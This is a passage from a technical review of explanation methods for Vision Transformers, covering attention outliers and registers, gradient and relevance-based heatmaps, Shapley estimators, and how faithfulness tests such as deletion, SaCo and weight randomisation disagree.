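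Spare tokens added to the model as registers took over the outliers' role of holding information about the whole picture. In a test on aircraft pictures, a classifier using one outlier token was right 73.3% of the time, and one using a register in a retrained model was right 71.1% of the time. Ordinary patch tokens held about as much information about their own position as before. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, and the four that the researchers normally used added less than 2% to the computation. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same or rose slightly.

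Baxevanakis and colleagues did not find the same link with model size. In OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, the "base" model had at least as many large vectors as the much bigger "huge" model. They also distinguished bright spots in the attention map from large vectors, which Darcet and colleagues had treated as the same thing. A bright spot means that the class token gives a token a lot of attention, while a large vector is a property of the token itself. In DINOv2-L, the second largest version they tested, some bright spots appeared where the final vectors were not unusually large.

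Part of this mismatch may arise because they measured the output of the last layer, while the attention in that layer is computed from the previous layer's output. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* reports that in DINOv2-L the largest vectors shrink in the last layer, which makes outliers hard to recognise there. A token could therefore have an unusually large vector when the class token attends to it, but one of ordinary size at the output.

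The same work traced the large vectors in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 to the feed-forward block of layer 6. The spots in the attention maps appeared after that block. Fewer than ten of its neurons were consistently very active at the positions of the large vectors. The researchers added an empty token, copied each of these neurons' highest activation into it and set the neurons to zero everywhere else. The large vectors moved to the new token and the spots disappeared, without any retraining. Doing the same with random neurons did not have this effect.

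The researchers could also move the spots to any patch by choosing where to put the activations, and could even arrange them in the shape of a heart. When they moved the spots outside the picture, accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. So a small edit to a trained Vision Transformer can change its attention map drastically without making it less accurate. Jain and Wallace had made a similar point about text. One reply was that their attention weights did not come from a real model, but that objection is weaker here because the edited model computes its own weights.

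The outliers help the model. When the researchers set the neurons to zero without providing a new token, OpenCLIP's accuracy fell by about 20%. Researchers have disagreed about how the outliers help. Darcet and colleagues could classify pictures from a single outlier, which suggests that it stores information about the picture. Others found that outliers are almost identical in every picture, which suggests that they act as a constant.

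Lappe and Giese offer a plausible reconciliation. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the vectors of the biggest register had an average similarity of 0.9989 across pictures, where 1 means they point in the same direction. But a few very large entries accounted for nearly all of that similarity. The model shrinks those entries before computing attention, so the remaining entries can carry information that differs from picture to picture.

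Other spots may transfer almost nothing. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head still distributes attention when there is nothing to collect. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) calls tokens that absorb attention regardless of their content "attention sinks", and cites evidence that their value vectors are close to zero, like that of patch b in the worked example. Darcet and colleagues saw something similar in OpenCLIP, where the outliers stood out in the queries and keys but not in the values.

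A bright spot on the sky can therefore mean that the model took information about the whole picture from that token, or that it took almost nothing from it. Neither case shows that the sky mattered. Someone auditing an X-ray model would need to rule out both before concluding from a bright corner that the model used a marker there.

### Whether a cleaner map is a more faithful one

Removing the spots makes attention maps look better and sometimes makes them more useful. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robot whose attention maps highlighted the same few places in all three cameras, in every frame. Average maps from different episodes had a correlation of 0.97. A map that hardly changes between scenes can't explain what the robot does in a particular one. After the developers added registers and other places for attention to go, the maps followed the robot's grippers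 and the objects it reached for. The developers found this useful for diagnosing failures. However, following the right object makes a map plausible, and it may still not show what caused the robot's actions. The developers also changed several things at once, so the registers may not account for all of the improvement.

Most of the other evidence also concerns where objects are. Darcet and colleagues used a method that finds objects from a model's internal features without labels. With DINOv2, registers raised the method's success rate on one set of photographs from 35.3% to 55.4%. With OpenCLIP, the rate fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%, perhaps because the values the method used for that model were already free of outliers.

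*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* measured how well attention maps overlapped with objects by dividing the area they shared by the total area they covered. Adding a register without retraining raised this score from 34.7% to 40.0% for OpenCLIP but only from 38.3% to 38.9% for DINOv2. The DINOv2 model trained with registers scored 33.9%, lower than the one without, although its maps looked clean. Even a higher score would not show that the model relied on the object.

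*DEX-AR* (2026), which explains vision-language models, comes closer to addressing faithfulness. It reports that the spots receive a lot of attention but have almost no gradient for the word the model predicts, and concludes that they do not drive the choice of that word. That would justify removing them from a map. But a gradient near zero can also mean that the model is already certain, so removing the tokens and checking whether the answer changes would be more convincing.

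*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* reports that removing a sink from the image in models with full attention left the answers nearly the same. The freed attention went to another sink in the text rather than to the object in question. The map changed much more than the answers did, so neither the old map nor the new one can be a close guide to what determined them.

Lappe and Giese tested clean maps more directly by removing either the registers or the patches from the last attention step in four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. If the map over the patches accounts for the model's output, the output should stay about the same without the registers. It did in the two smaller models, with 21 million and 86 million parameters. As model size increased, the patches alone gave an output increasingly different from the full one, and in the largest model the registers alone came closer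 to the full output than the patches did.

The difference also affected classification. When Lappe and Giese trained a classifier on the full output and then gave it the output from the patches alone, it did poorly for both larger models. In one picture, the clean map of the largest model highlighted patches whose combined contribution had a similarity of −0.009 to the total output of the attention step, so they contributed almost nothing to the direction of that output. This was an extreme case, and pictures varied widely in how much attention went to the registers.

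A clean map can therefore leave out most of what the class token receives in the last layer. The patches can still matter, because the registers must have collected their information about the picture from them in earlier layers. Registers also didn't necessarily make the maps less faithful, since in the largest model without registers, most of the output came through the shortcut rather than from the patches. Lappe and Giese suggest building models without registers and without a class token that carries information through the hidden layers, but they don't know whether this would reduce accuracy.

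People commonly leave the registers out when they draw attention maps, which adds to the problem. *AGNFormer I* (2026), which applies a transformer to the spectra of active galaxies, follows this practice. Suppose the class token gives 70% of its attention to registers and 30% to patches. After rescaling, the map shows only the 30% and looks as complete as any other. In a model without registers, the viewer can at least tell from a bright spot on the sky that something odd is happening.

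Printing the missing share of attention next to the map would be an easy improvement. The robot's developers already track how much attention goes to each group of tokens and found those figures useful too. Lappe and Giese's results suggest that, for DINOv2's two smaller sizes, a map over the patches accounts for most of what attention adds to the class token in the last layer. For the larger sizes, a user should assume it does not until someone has cut off the registers and checked.

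## Methods that combine attention with gradients, relevance or Shapley values

Attention maps leave out the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks, look the same for every class, and can't show evidence against an answer. Researchers have tried to address these problems by weighting attention with gradients, by distributing the class score backwards through the whole network, or by hiding patches in many combinations and averaging the effects.

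### Weighting attention by gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, start from the attention weights of every layer and one chosen class. A backward pass gives the gradient of that class's score with respect to each weight. They multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

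Ā = mean over heads of max(0, ∇A ⊙ A)

Here ∇A holds the gradients and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The method then combines the layers much as rollout does, starting with R = I and replacing R with R + ĀR at each layer. The heatmap is the class token's row of the final R, drawn over the patches. This method is often called gradient attention rollout.

In the earlier example with patches a and b, the last-layer map gave 0.2 to a and 0.8 to b. Suppose the gradients for "malignant" are 5 for a and −1 for b. The products are 1 and −0.8, so that layer's map for "malignant" shows only a. If the gradients for "benign" are −5 and 1, the map for "benign" shows only b.

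The gradients also depend on the value vectors. The gradient for a weight is the dot product of the value vector that the weight multiplies and the gradient of the score with respect to the head's output. If b's value vector were close to zero, b would almost disappear from the map despite its weight of 0.8. Heads that hardly affect the score have small gradients, so they no longer dominate the average.

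Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object in *AttnLRP* that the map still leaves out evidence against the answer. In the map for "malignant", b looks irrelevant even though it lowered the score. The feed-forward blocks affect the map only through the gradients, which can be close to zero when the model's confidence is already very high.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, multiplies the gradients by relevance instead of attention. Relevance is a share of the class score passed back through the network. On photographs of two objects, the method gave a different map for each object, while most other methods gave nearly the same map for both.

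Explaining the correct class instead of the predicted one helped only slightly on average. When the researchers removed pixels, starting with those marked as most important, the model's average accuracy was 17.0% with maps for the predicted class and 16.0% with maps for the correct class (lower is better). The two classes are usually the same, which limits the possible difference. Plain relevance propagation, with the rules of the time, scored 41.9% for both classes.

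The extra computing time is modest. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) timed plain rollout on ViT-B/16 at 0.011 seconds per picture, gradient-weighted rollout at 0.043 seconds, and the version with relevance at 0.182 seconds.

### Noisy layers and flat heads

Most of the benefit of the relevance version came from the end of the network. In the same removal test, using only the layer nearest the output gave 18.0%, almost as good as using all the layers, while using only a layer near the input gave 27.3%.

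In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) examined across many methods how multiplying small numbers layer after layer can leave a map close to zero everywhere. One rollout method did worse than a random map on a base-size Vision Transformer for this reason. They proposed computing a separate map from each layer to the output and adding the maps together. They also found that the early layers mostly added noise. When they dropped these layers one by one, they found that the middle layer was a good place to start, which for ViT-B/16 would mean skipping the first six layers.

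Skipping layers improved several methods, but the shortened calculation shares a weakness with the last-layer map. It identifies which of the middle layer's tokens mattered without tracing their contents back to the image. Some of the apparent noise could also accurately reflect a computation that spreads over the whole image.

Ayyar and colleagues instead filter the values within each head. They multiply each head's attention across the layers separately, then set values above that head's mean plus K standard deviations to 1 and the rest to 0, for a K the user chooses. They then add up the heads to make the final map, weighting each by its highest value. This prevents heads with flat attention from diluting the others and takes 0.012 seconds per image. A class-specific version first multiplies attention by its gradients and takes 0.030 seconds.

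The filter assumes that rare, high values mark important regions. But the bright spots on empty background are also rare and high, so the filter could keep patches that a viewer should ignore. Achtibat and colleagues cite Gildenblat, who did the opposite and reduced noise in rollout by discarding the strongest values. Both filters can make a map clearer, but neither adds information about the value vectors, and only the class-specific version uses the model's output.

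### Passing the score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the score of a chosen class and divides it among the numbers that produced it, one layer at a time, until it reaches the patches. Its conservation rule requires the total to stay the same in every layer:

Σᵢ Rᵢ (layer l − 1) = Σⱼ Rⱼ (layer l)

In a linear layer, LRP gives each input relevance in proportion to its contribution. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a total of 2, LRP splits a relevance of 2 into 3 and −1, so it can show evidence against an answer. At a shortcut connection, it can also divide relevance according to what each side contributed, while rollout always gives each side half.

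Individual relevance scores can become very large even when their total is conserved. If two contributions are 1,001 and −1,000, a relevance of 1 is split into 1,001 and −1,000. The total is still 1, but the map would show two very large influences. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* rescales relevance at the shortcuts to prevent this.

Attention needs further rules because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image. For the product 3 × 4 = 12, the basic LRP formula assigns all 12 to each factor, or 24 in total. AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, gives each factor half. For the weight Aⱼᵢ, with which token j attends to token i, the rule is

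R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚRⱼₚ / 2Oⱼₚ

where V holds the values, O is the head's output, Rⱼₚ is the relevance of entry p of that output for token j, and the sum runs over the entries. The values receive the other half by the same formula, summed over j. Relevance assigned to the values goes straight back to the tokens they came from. Relevance assigned to the weights has to pass through softmax to reach the queries and keys.

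For softmax, AttnLRP uses

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

where xᵢ is a score before softmax, sᵢ the resulting weight and Rᵢ the relevance of that weight. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the others none, the scores receive 0.67, −0.24 and 0. These add up to about 0.42, so more than half of the relevance has gone.

Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing part to a bias term. Softmax produces equal, nonzero weights even when every attention score is zero, so part of its output does not come from the scores. Counting the bias as an extra input preserves the total, but the patches alone no longer account for the whole class score.

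Earlier methods passed all the relevance to the scores. This can assign relevance to a score of zero, and the next step divides by that zero. In a language model answering a question about Mount Everest, two such rules produced relevances of up to about 10¹⁵, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

A simpler alternative, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values. It therefore shows what information the class token received but not why the model attended to the patches that information came from.

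For images, the choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP matters less than using the γ-rule, which reduces noise by giving extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the total. With γ = 1, contributions of 3 and −1 become 2.4 and −0.4, so the total is still 2. On ViT-B/16, the rule raised CP-LRP's score in a faithfulness test from 2.53 to 6.06. AttnLRP scored 6.19 with the same rule.

The γ-rule reduces noise partly by shrinking the evidence against an answer, which LRP was supposed to preserve. Users also have to tune γ for each model and dataset. If they tune it on a faithfulness test, a good score on that test becomes weaker evidence that the map is faithful.

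AttnLRP accounts for more of what plain attention leaves out than gradient weighting does, because it covers the values, the feed-forward blocks, the skip connections and the sign of each contribution. It is also fairly fast, at 0.09 seconds per image in measurements by Ayyar and colleagues.

### Why new attention designs need new rules

LRP needs a suitable rule for each operation in the network. For example, a standard approximation would lose about 99% of the relevance at layer normalisation, which rescales tokens, so AttnLRP treats the divisor in that step as a constant. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* had rules only for self-attention, where the tokens of one sequence exchange information. Chefer and colleagues developed their simpler method partly for models in which one set of tokens attends to another, such as text tokens attending to image tokens.

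Two correct ways of computing the same function can give different explanations. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a model computes it as (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 gets a relevance of 12 and the other factors get 6 each, but if it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each.

This matters for models with linear attention, such as EfficientViT. Multiplying the queries, keys and values in a different order would leave the model's answers unchanged but could change its LRP heatmap. You et al. confirmed such differences in small linear-attention models trained on handwritten digits.

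*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) avoids the need for rules for whole architectures by passing relevance back through the graph of basic operations that software already records to compute gradients. That should make new designs easier to support, but each basic operation still needs a rule, and the order of multiplication may still affect the result. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) identifies another omission, the relevance of position.

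### Two patches with the same evidence

Suppose a hospital stamps the same marker in two corners of an X-ray, and a model's pneumonia score is 0.9 when either or both markers are visible and 0 when neither is. A developer who hid one marker at a time would see no change in the score, assign both markers an importance of zero, and wrongly conclude that the model ignored them.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a patch's effect over all combinations of the others:

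φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here n is the number of patches, S is any set of patches without patch i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the score when only the patches in S are visible. The Shapley value is the average gain from revealing patch i when the patches are revealed in random order. Each marker is revealed before the other half the time, adding 0.9, and after it half the time, adding nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0 = 0.45, and the two markers' values add up to the full score of 0.9.

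The zero correctly answers the question "What would change if only this marker were missing?" The 0.45 answers "What is this marker's fair share of the score?" Neither number reveals that one marker is enough, as a comparison with two other models shows:

| How the model uses the two patches | Drop when one is hidden | Score with only one visible | Shapley value of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
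| Either is enough | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Each adds 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Both are necessary | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |

A Shapley map would look the same for all three models. Developers need the first column of numbers to see whether removing one marker would fix the problem, and the second to find every marker that could trigger the answer.

Gradients and relevance can also differ here. If a network adds up the signals from both markers and caps the total at 0.9, the gradient is zero for both, because a small change to either signal has no effect. LRP would split the 0.9 equally. But if attention selects only one marker, LRP could give that marker nearly all the relevance.

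You and colleagues use the effect of removing one input as their reference for LRP, and on text classification CP-LRP matched it better than AttnLRP did. That result doesn't settle which method is more faithful, because in the example of the markers, a method that gave both markers zero would match the reference perfectly.

### A second model that estimates Shapley values

Computing exact Shapley values for an image with 196 patches would require evaluating about 10⁵⁹ combinations of patches. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of combinations. Achtibat and colleagues grouped the pixels into 100 regions and used 2,000 samples per image.

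ViT Shapley moves most of this work into training. Covert, Kim and Lee's software for the method, *vit shapley*, has separate training steps for the classifier, a surrogate and an explainer. Park (2026) sets out the calculations in *Learning to estimate shapley values with vision transformers (ViT-Shapley)*.

The surrogate is a Vision Transformer that handles incomplete pictures. Attention masking hides patches by preventing other tokens from attending to them, so the picture needs no black squares. The original classifier may still give odd predictions for incomplete pictures because it was trained on complete ones. The surrogate is therefore trained to match, for each incomplete picture, the original classifier's prediction for the complete one.

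The explainer takes a complete picture and outputs a value for every patch. During training, the software hides random sets of patches and adjusts the explainer to reduce

(v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ)²

where v now comes from the surrogate and v(∅) is its score with every patch hidden. The values for all the patches must add up to the difference between the scores for the complete and the empty picture. For the two markers, each value should be as close as possible to 0.9, but together they must equal 0.9. The best compromise is 0.45 each, so the explainer can learn Shapley values without anyone computing them first.

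Once trained, the explainer needs only one forward pass per picture, but training it takes a lot of compute. In *SALVAGE*, Naouar, Raum and colleagues (2025) trained explainers for about 18,000 steps, with 64 pictures per step and 32 masks per picture, or roughly 37 million masked pictures. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) notes that a separate explainer also doubles storage and requires a second pass for each prediction, and proposes attaching a smaller branch to the original model instead.

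Plain attention ignores the model's output, whereas ViT Shapley's values describe changes in a class score and can be negative. They also account for redundancy. But the explainer approximates the surrogate, which itself only approximates the classifier. Naouar and colleagues warn that an explainer is not guaranteed to agree with its classifier, especially on unfamiliar data. A hospital that buys a new scanner would have to check both the classifier and the explainer again.

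The surrogate can also lead the explainer to credit the wrong evidence. Suppose the original classifier relies only on a hospital's marker, and that hospital's X-rays are also unusually bright. When the marker is hidden, the surrogate can learn to predict the classifier's output from the brightness. The explainer would then assign importance to bright patches that the classifier never used.

Naouar and colleagues address two other weaknesses of ViT Shapley. It treats probabilities as ordinary numbers, and its random masks often produce too few images in which the model's prediction changes, or too few in which it stays the same. Their method learns one value for each patch when it is visible and another when it is hidden, converts the sum of these values into a probability, and chooses masks using its current estimates of importance. These changes may improve the estimates, but each patch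 still ends up with a single value.

Sumiyasu (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, shows how much a single score per patch can leave out. A classifier saw only 4% of the patches from images it had previously identified correctly. It was right 25% of the time when Shapley values determined which patches it saw, and 90% of the time when the choice also accounted for how patches worked together. The patches with the highest Shapley values may repeat the same evidence, while a useful combination includes patches that look unimportant on their own.

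## How heatmaps are tested for faithfulness, and why the tests disagree

A trained network's true reasons are unknown, so researchers test a heatmap's faithfulness indirectly. They remove the parts of the image that the heatmap ranks highest and measure how the model's answer changes, or they randomize the model's weights and check whether the heatmap changes. These tests often rank the same methods differently, and in some of them an established method scores about the same as a random ranking.

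### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two tests that are now standard. The deletion test removes pixels, starting with those the heatmap ranks most important, and records the model's probability for the class after each step. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities, and a smaller area is better. Suppose a model gives "malignant" a probability of 0.9, and an analyst removes the image a quarter at a time. With one heatmap's ranking, the probability falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The average of all five values, which approximates the area, is 0.30. With another heatmap's ranking, the probability falls to 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, for an average of 0.58, so the first heatmap better identified the pixels the model relied on.

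The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the most important pixels first. Here a larger area is better.

Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Petsiuk and colleagues wanted tests that did not depend on human opinion.

Deletion tends to favour heatmaps concentrated on a few patches, while insertion tends to favour more diffuse ones because they restore secondary evidence early. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion mostly uses images close to the original, whereas insertion starts from a blank one.

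The deletion and insertion tests use only the order in which a heatmap ranks the pixels, so a heatmap can highlight far too much of the image without scoring worse. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) compares two heatmaps of the same image, one of which highlights much more than the model needs. A doctor would see two very different explanations, but both heatmaps scored 0.118 on deletion, and they scored 0.981 and 0.986 on insertion.

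Some researchers also remove the least important patches first, which should leave the model's answer intact for as long as possible. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) scores a heatmap by subtracting the area under the most-important-first curve from the area under the least-important-first curve. On ImageNet, its own method, BiCAM, scored 0.382, and an earlier method, AGCAM, scored 0.369. But AGCAM was slightly better at finding the patches that most affected the answer (an area of 0.161 against BiCAM's 0.165, where lower is better), so BiCAM's lead came from ranking the unimportant patches.

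Attention rollout came last of four methods in that comparison, with a score of 0.269. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), by contrast, a small Vision Transformer with rollout had less than half the deletion area of either family of convolutional networks. But deletion area also depends on how quickly each network loses confidence as pixels are removed, so this result doesn't show that rollout is the better explanation method. A fair comparison of heatmap methods has to use the same network for all of them.

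### A blacked-out patch is still something to look at

Painting a patch black replaces its contents with a black square, which the model may never have been shown in training. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region on a plain background might make a classifier predict "balloon". They therefore started the insertion test from a blurred picture, but kept a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier could often fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings. With a constant colour, the predicted probability may fall because evidence has been removed or because the picture has become unlike the training images, and the deletion curve looks the same in both cases.

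Jain, Salman and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). When they blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 classified it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which parts were missing. When they blacked out a random half of each ImageNet picture, the network's predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Even with only a quarter of each picture missing, most predictions had little to do with the original.

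They then checked whether a deletion-style test could identify a good explanation. For each network they compared four explanations: its own, one from a network of the same design trained from a different starting point, one from a network of the other design, and a random one. On ResNet-50, covering the top regions from any of the four with black squares changed the answers at about the same rate. The test was measuring damage from the squares and didn't separate the network's own explanation from a random one.

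In tests that remove parts of an image, choosing the parts at random can even look better than using a real heatmap method. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that scattered holes can confuse a model more than one connected gap of the same total size. Audits that mask patches of medical scans have the same problem.

Retraining helps to some extent. After Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on pictures with half of the patches missing, removing patches changed its answers much less often. But a retrained network may rely on different evidence from the one in use, so a heatmap that passes the test on the retrained network could still be wrong about the original.

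### Taking a patch out of the computation

A convolutional filter needs a number at every position, but attention works on any number of tokens, so a Vision Transformer doesn't need a filler colour. The analyst can delete a patch's token before the first layer. The remaining tokens keep their position embeddings, so they still encode where their patches were in the image. Attention masking has the same effect as deletion. In every layer, the software sets all attention scores towards the token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of exactly zero, so no other token receives anything from the patch.

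The masking has to start in the first layer, because by layer 12 a patch's information has already reached other tokens.

When Jain and colleagues dropped tokens from a small Vision Transformer, the test worked as it should. Dropping tokens according to the model's own explanation changed the most answers, followed by using the explanation from a network of the same design. Using the ResNet's explanation or a random one had little effect. Training the transformer on incomplete pictures made hardly any difference, which suggests that missing tokens were not very unusual input even without that training.

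Attention masking still has side effects. It increases the attention weights on the remaining patches, and the positions of the missing tokens could in principle reveal an object's outline. Masking is also harder to apply to Swin, which merges neighbouring patches and needs a value for each of them.

### Seven methods on breast MRI

The choice of replacement can decide whether a study finds any difference between heatmap methods. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven methods on a model that classifies breast MRI scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". A DINOv3 Vision Transformer encodes each slice of the scan, and a second transformer combines the slices. They trained the model on 792 single-breast scans and tested the heatmaps on 116 others.

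They removed patches in steps of 5% and replaced them in four ways. "Black" and "white" were values ten standard deviations below and above the mean, outside the range of any test scan. The third method used the darkest value in the same scan, and the fourth used attention masking. The table gives deletion scores, so lower is better.

| Method | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking | Attention masking, class-agnostic version |
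| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 or 0.445 | 0.444 |
| Last-layer attention | – | – | – | – | 0.407 |
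| Attention rollout | – | – | – | – | 0.413 |

(Grad-SAM and GMAR are further ways of weighting attention by gradients. Poolpol and colleagues give two different figures for GMAR under attention masking.)

With black patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and random order 0.355, and their confidence intervals overlapped. All the black-patch scores are close to 0.33, the probability that a model with no information would give each of three classes. The black patches probably ruined the model's prediction regardless of their order.

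With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and random order scored 0.512. Grad-CAM's score barely changed. The gap opened because removing random patches did much less damage when they weren't replaced with black squares.

Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking as the most principled option, and the results support them. But using the darkest value in each scan separated Grad-CAM from random order almost as well (0.323 against 0.476), so extreme values seem to have caused most of the problem. This alternative is useful for convolutional networks, which cannot use attention masking.

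HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin designed to be more faithful than Grad-CAM, did worse than Grad-CAM in every column except the last.

Which method ranked first also depended on the test. Grad-CAM had the best insertion score (0.637, against 0.621 for gradient attention rollout), while gradient attention rollout did better on the first 30% of deletions (0.110 against 0.117). The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so it is fairest to treat the two methods as tied.

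Attention-only maps are the same for every class, which puts them at a disadvantage in a test that tracks one class. To correct for this, Poolpol and colleagues made class-agnostic versions of the other methods by averaging their maps over the three classes and ignoring the signs of the gradients. This removed much of those methods' lead over attention-only maps. Gradient attention rollout went from 0.336 to 0.409, about the same as last-layer attention, and Grad-CAM scored 0.475, clearly worse than both.

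They conclude that class-specific methods owe part of their advantage to having information about the class. That seems right, although ignoring signs may also have harmed Grad-CAM, because a feature that lowers a score then counts as much as one that raises it. And if a doctor wants to know why the model answered "malignant", the explanation should contain information about that class.

The model was right only 57% of the time and found only 53% of the malignant cases. Poolpol and colleagues reply, correctly, that a heatmap should reflect the model however good the model is. But a better model might rely more on the lesion itself, which could change how the methods rank. The study covers one task and one architecture.

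### A score that compares groups of pixels

Deletion tests remove pixels cumulatively, so the later removals reveal little. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a Vision Transformer lost more than 0.9 of its confidence in "linnet" once the top 30% of pixels were removed. This happened whether the pixels were ranked by an established explanation method, by raw attention or by a random map, and all three scored high on a standard test.

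Their alternative, the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient (SaCo), removes one group of pixels at a time:

1. Sort the pixels by importance, divide them into equal groups (usually ten) and add up the importance in each group.
2. Replace one group with the image's mean colour, record how far the model's confidence falls, and restore the group before trying the next.
3. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with more importance caused at least as large a fall, add the difference in importance to the total. If it caused a smaller fall, subtract the difference.
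4. Divide the total by the sum of all the differences, which gives a score between −1 and 1.

For example, suppose three groups have importance 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers confidence by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. Removing the first group lowers confidence more than removing either of the others, which matches the importance ranking, so the score adds the differences in importance, 3 and 5. Removing the second group lowers confidence less than removing the third, which contradicts the ranking, so the score subtracts their difference, 2. Dividing by the sum of the three differences gives (3 + 5 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A random map scores zero on average because each comparison is equally likely to go either way.

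Wu and colleagues tested ten methods on three Vision Transformers and three image datasets. Random maps always scored near zero on SaCo, but on four older tests they sometimes beat established methods, including the relevance method from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. Integrated gradients came first on three of those older tests, which remove the most important pixels first, and last on the fourth, which removes the least important first.

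They also built up an attention-based method in steps and scored each version on ImageNet:

| Attention used | Without gradients | With gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last layer only | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| All layers | 0.25 | 0.46 |

Using gradients improved the score more than adding layers did. Even the best version scores far below 1, so many of its comparisons between groups must have been reversed.

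SaCo also has weaknesses. It fills removed regions with the mean colour instead of masking attention, so the replacement can still distort the result. When evidence is redundant, removing one group at a time barely changes the model's confidence, so tiny accidental differences decide the comparison. A difference of 0.001 between two falls in confidence counts as much as a difference of 0.5.

The number of groups also affects the scores. The gradient-weighted method of Chefer and colleagues scored 0.60 with five groups, 0.46 with ten and 0.37 with twenty. Another method, ATTCAT, scored far lower than it with five groups (0.32) but almost as high with twenty (0.36).

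SaCo's scores correlated only weakly with those of the older tests (0.18 to 0.22), while the older tests correlated 0.48 with one another on average. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that SaCo captures something the others miss. It might, but a low correlation alone doesn't establish which test is right. Grad-CAM scored only 0.11 on SaCo, far below the method of Chefer and colleagues, yet the two methods tied on breast MRI. The studies used different models, images and replacements, and possibly different adaptations of Grad-CAM, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown.

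### Scrambling the model

Randomisation checks avoid the problem of missing patches because they don't alter the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input. A heatmap that depends on what the network has learned should change. In a second check, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A heatmap that explains how images relate to their labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

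Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation still produced a clear outline of a bird when every weight in the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues got similar pictures from an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird's outline stayed visible through several rounds of randomisation, and the maps remained similar when the comparison ignored plus and minus signs. When it included them, the similarity fell to about zero almost immediately. The method multiplies gradients by the image's pixel values, so some of the picture always shows through. A user who sees the heatmap in a single colour could easily mistake that outline for evidence about the model.

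Failing the check is strong evidence against a method, but passing is weak evidence for it, because even a heatmap of noise computed from the weights would pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that random weights may make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a map could change for that reason alone.

The check also works on transformers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used it on a new design and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. On a standard Vision Transformer, attention maps and attention rollout always fail the first step, which randomises the linear layer that computes the class scores. This changes the model's answers but not the attention weights, which come from earlier layers.

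### What the impossibility theorems rule out

For some questions, none of the best-known heatmap methods is reliable, so testing cannot find one that is. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, and integrated gradients have both properties.

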